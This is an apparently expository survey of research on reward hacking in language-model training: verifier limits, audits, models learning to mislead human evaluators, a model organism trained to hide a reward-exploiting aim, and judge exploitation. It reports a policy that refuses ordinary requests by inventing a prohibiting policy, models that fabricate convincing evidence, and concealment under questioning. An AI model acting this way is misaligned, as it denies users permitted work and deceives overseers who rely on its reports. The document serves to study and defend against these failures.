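Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and policy versions isn't enough to tell whether a policy is producing wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They compare one possible answer key, under which every accepted answer is correct, with another under which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, and training uses only the verdicts, so with the same random choices, every batch of answers and every policy update is identical. An alarm based on this record would therefore go off equally often whether or not any accepted answers were wrong.

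A developer can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. For any accepted answer, some answer keys that fit the record mark it correct and others mark it wrong. Whatever method the developer uses to label that answer, the label will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of these keys.

The third proof shows that no adjustment based only on the record, even one that doesn't identify individual errors, can guarantee fewer errors without also risking correct answers. Two answer keys can disagree about which answers are correct and which are errors, so a change that removes errors under one key removes correct answers under the other. This also applies to the KL penalty, because it depends only on the policy and its starting model.

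These are limits on guarantees that must hold for every possible key. They don't show that every monitor fails in practice, and how much they matter depends on the assumptions:

- The verifier stays fixed. A developer who adds new tests during training may gain information about correctness, which the proofs don't allow for. Switching to another judge with the same blind spots would add little.
- The verifier rejects no correct answers. Dropping this assumption doesn't weaken the proofs, because it only increases the number of keys that fit the record.
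- Nobody has outside knowledge of correctness. This is the assumption that real developers most often escape. Anyone who knows that a sum has a single value can rule out every key that marks two different values as correct.

People also have outside knowledge about honesty and harm, but it is less precise and they disagree about it more. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in an LLM judge and explore whether an AI agent can tell from training logs when a policy begins to exploit them. Success would not contradict the proofs, because the agent can use its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

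### How audits restore control

To address this, Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers by getting a trusted label of correct or wrong for each. At each training step, they estimate which change to the policy would make the audited errors less likely. They then remove any part of that change that would alter how fast the verifier's overall acceptance rate is rising. Because the correction leaves that speed unchanged, any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct accepted answers. Without removing that part, the correction can make both less likely, as happened early in one of their simulations.

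If the audits cover every accepted error that the policy writes, and the correction remains strong enough, the share of errors among accepted answers after time *t* is at most

q(0) × e^(−st) + D/(4s) × (1 − e^(−st))

Here *q*(0) is the share at the start, *s* is the strength of the correction, and *D* is an upper limit on the pull toward errors. The original errors fade exponentially, and the remaining share is at most *D*/(4*s*). With *D* at 0.4, a strength of 1 limits the final share to 10%, and a strength of 2 limits it to 5%.

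To test the method on a language model, the researchers had Qwen2-0.5B replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

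Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final policy's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

This is good evidence that audits can work without covering everything, but the conditions were favorable. There was one obvious way to cheat, and every audit was right. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers is also a lot of work. In the earlier example of a training round with 16,000 answers, if the verifier accepted half, developers would have to audit 2,000 in that round alone. They could audit a smaller random sample and give each error they find more weight. The correction would then be right on average, but noisy. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of answers that are never audited, or errors that the auditors mistake for correct answers.

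### Whether people can be the auditors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people recognize a policy's wrong answers before and after it trains on a reward. The researchers had answer keys for both tasks they used. In one, a policy based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a program to solve a problem.

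The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the story answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with 10 minutes per program, and could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

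For the story questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built for that task and another against a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded a program if it passed its two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple ones. The table compares people's judgments before and after training. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both times.

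| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | All judgments that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers that people approved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved more of the policies' answers after training, although the answers' correctness barely changed. They checked the trained policy's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained policies supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained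 policy's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original policy's program.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the policy's activations. The method did little better than chance, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger.

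### The critique and the reply

The paper presents this as the result of a standard training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. On the story questions, both reward models saw only the question, the two options and the policy's answer, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it against the story. The training code also cut the stories to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

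They then repaired the setup with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The results in Chandna and colleagues' critique don't fully support its claim that the missing text caused the entire original decline. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it no longer fell as reward increased. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right, but the decline also depended on the choice of model or the prompts. They repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. For the programming tasks, they found that the original code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions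 and limited answers to 384 tokens. This may have favored dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't test it. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the story to simulate weak supervision, since people with little time can't check a long article either. They also noted that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they never prompted the policy to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

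The critique is right that the story experiments don't show what ordinary training does when the necessary information is available. Hiding the story from the reward model may fairly simulate a hurried judge, but hiding most of it from the policy left the policy no way to improve by answering more accurately. The paper doesn't mention either choice. But the critique doesn't invalidate the measurements of human judgment or, so far, the programming result. People approved many more wrong answers after a policy had trained on a signal that didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That condition is unrealistic for a reading test, but it may be common in open-ended work, where a policy can be unable to find the right answer and its judge unable to recognize it.

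People with a few minutes per answer would therefore make poor auditors. In the comparison, they would have missed 70% of the wrong answers the policy gave after training with the general reward model, and a correction based on their audits could have steered the policy toward the errors they missed. Auditors with more time, better tools or more expertise might do much better. The correct options in the story task come from people who worked without a time limit.

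### A model trained to hide its aim

An auditor could ask the policy whether it is exploiting its reward model, rather than check its answers. Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this in 2025 by building a model that exploits biases in reward models and hides this. Four teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it publicly (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

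The training had three stages. The first used synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Next, direct preference optimization taught the model to prefer answers that exploited these biases, though the training pairs left out five of them. In the last stage, the model learned to resist questions about its aim. One of the 52 biases was a strong bias against answers that admit to flaws caused by training, so concealment was also a way to get a higher score from the reward model.

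The second stage also made the model exploit the five biases it had never practiced, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of habits. Before the last stage, an automated interviewer could get the model to explain this aim. Afterward, the model almost never did, even when the interviewer already knew about the aim or wrote the beginning of the model's reply.

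Sheshadri and colleagues found more evidence in the model's activations. They used a tool that separates activations into features, and one feature was active on the words where the model exploited a bias. It was also active on unrelated technical text. They already knew what to look for, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

The researchers built this behavior on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it. It does show that a language model can learn such an aim, apply it to new cases and hide it under standard questioning. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its training went well. A detector that works on a purpose-built model may fail on one whose behavior arose unintentionally, as the failed attempt to detect misleading programs suggests.

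### Rubrics and judges for open-ended work

Developers increasingly use rubrics to reward open-ended work. A rubric for a medical question might include criteria such as naming the likely diagnosis, mentioning a drug interaction and advising the user to see a doctor. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This replaces one vague judgment with several narrower ones that people can inspect.

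Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is the one described earlier that made more mistakes as training went on. On answers from the untrained policy, it disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, disagreed on about 8% in both fields.

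The stronger judge reduced exploitation but did not end it. Throughout training, the panel unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that this judge newly marked as met. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

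Errors can come from the rubric as well as the judge, because a rubric can leave out what matters. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false claims. An accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6 out of 10, while an answer with all nine facts and a dangerous falsehood scores 9.

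Training with the stronger judge on medical questions had this kind of effect. The panel of three language models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The comparison shows that better grading can't make up for an incomplete rubric. It can't show which answers people would prefer, because the panel also consists of language models.

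Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The difference between the likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and peaked at about the same time, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. The measure relies on the policy's own understanding of the rubric, so it shouldn't be expected to reveal mistakes that the policy and the panel share.

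### When stronger judges fail too

Checking a policy with a stronger judge works only if the policy hasn't learned to fool that judge too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When the judges scored without reasoning first, policies trained with them earned rising rewards, but their gold scores eventually fell, whatever the judge's size. With judges that had learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, but the policies had learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B as well as the smaller judges.

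When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama 3.1 8B model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as an essay on good habits, by claiming that a policy prohibited them. It then invented that policy, marked its response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The trick still worked on the gold judge after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it.

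The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the creative-writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. This policy scored 89.6% there, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A person would see immediately that the essay was missing, so reading a few answers can catch failures that several judges miss, although it wouldn't catch the subtler errors in Wen and colleagues' study.

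Using several judges helps only where their errors differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of judges as the reward and includes their disagreement in the training signal. But *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, combining them doesn't remove it, and the trained model learns to refuse. Other work tries to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict which known flaws in a judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges.

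In debate, a second speaker helps the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions. A weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

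Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. For a developer without an answer key, the stability matters more than the higher peak.

The critic can also undermine debate. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Mathematical mistakes are often easy to demonstrate once someone points them out, but a critic may have less evidence to cite when the dispute is about whether advice was wise or a summary was fair.

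### What proof checkers add

Mathematics has a better remedy, because a program can check an entire proof. The policy writes its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check needs no labeler or known solution, so it can supply a reward even for problems nobody has solved. Length, confidence and flattery don't affect the result. For a fixed formal statement, the checker accepts almost no wrong proofs unless it has a bug or developers leave gaps in how they use it. For example, Lean lets a writer fill a missing step with the word "sorry" and only gives a warning, so a training system has to reject such proofs itself.

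A checked proof doesn't show that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting the natural number 5 from the natural number 3. A statement that overlooks these conventions may be true for reasons unrelated to the original question. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

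If the policy writes the statement as well as the proof, it can earn reward by proving something easier than the problem it was given. A learned judge that compares the statement with the original problem can catch some of these cases, but its errors then affect the reward. People or learned judges are also needed to assess whether a theorem is worth proving and whether the policy's English summary describes it fairly, because the proof checker tests neither.
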